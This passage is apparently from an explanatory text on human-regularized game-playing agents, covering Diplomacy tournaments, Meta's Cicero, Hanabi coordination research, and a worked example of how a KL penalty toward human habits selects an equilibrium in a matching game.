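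Two of the agents played in a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. Both agents had a higher average score than every participant who played more than two games, and they came first and third in a rating based on all the results. Later in 2022, Meta built Cicero, which combines the same kind of planning with a language model so that it can also negotiate. Over 40 games in an online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game.

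Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) used human games to model players of different skill levels. They trained an agent to respond well to that model, with a penalty for departing from human play, and applied a similar penalty during the agent's search. The agent did better than human experts did when playing with a varied group of people. In a second test, experts played repeatedly with this agent and with one trained only to respond to imitated human play, and the first agent did better.

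Unlike quantilal policies, these agents limit action probabilities by an average measure, so they can still visit rare states much more often than the reference does. The tournaments tested whether human behaviour can guide separate agents towards a good equilibrium, which is one of the difficulties that separately controlled quantilal agents face. They did not test protection against a wrong reward, because the stated reward is the game's real score.

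The matching game from earlier shows when such guidance works. Two agents choose L or R and earn 1 if they match. Suppose people choose L 90% of the time, and each agent has a KL penalty with a weight of 0.5 for departing from this habit. The only equilibrium is then for both agents to play L about 98% of the time. Without the penalty, both playing R would also be an equilibrium. If people choose L and R equally often, the same penalty leads each agent to choose independently at random with equal probability, so they fail to match half the time.
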